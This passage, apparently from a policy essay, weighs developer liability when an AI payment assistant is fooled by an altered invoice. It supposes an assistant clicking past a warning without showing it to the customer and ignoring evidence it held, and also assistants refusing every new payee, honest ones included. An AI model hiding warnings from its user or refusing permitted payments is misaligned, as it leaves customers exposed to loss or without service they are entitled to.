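The argument for making the developer bear the loss is that the developer trains the assistant, decides when it asks for confirmation, and can correct a fault for every customer at once. A $100,000 improvement that prevented 1,000 losses of $500 each would save $500,000 in total, but no single customer would pay for it. A liable developer would have a reason to make the improvement and could include the cost of the remaining losses in its price.

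Under US law, customers may find it hard to make developers pay. Participants at a symposium held by the Consumer Bankers Association doubted that many people would bring small claims, because of the legal costs and because developers' contracts often rule out class actions. Courts are often reluctant to apply product liability to purely financial losses. A small developer might be unable to pay after one attack on thousands of accounts, so making developers bear the loss might require insurance.

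Developer liability should also be limited, because no assistant could detect the fraud from the altered invoice alone. If developers had to pay whenever a fraudster succeeded, they might make their assistants refuse every new payee, including honest plumbers who had changed banks. A narrower rule would make the developer liable if the assistant ignored evidence it had, such as last year's invoice with a different account number, or clicked past a warning without showing it to the customer. A court could apply that rule using the assistant's records, without deciding whether the assistant had understood either invoice.
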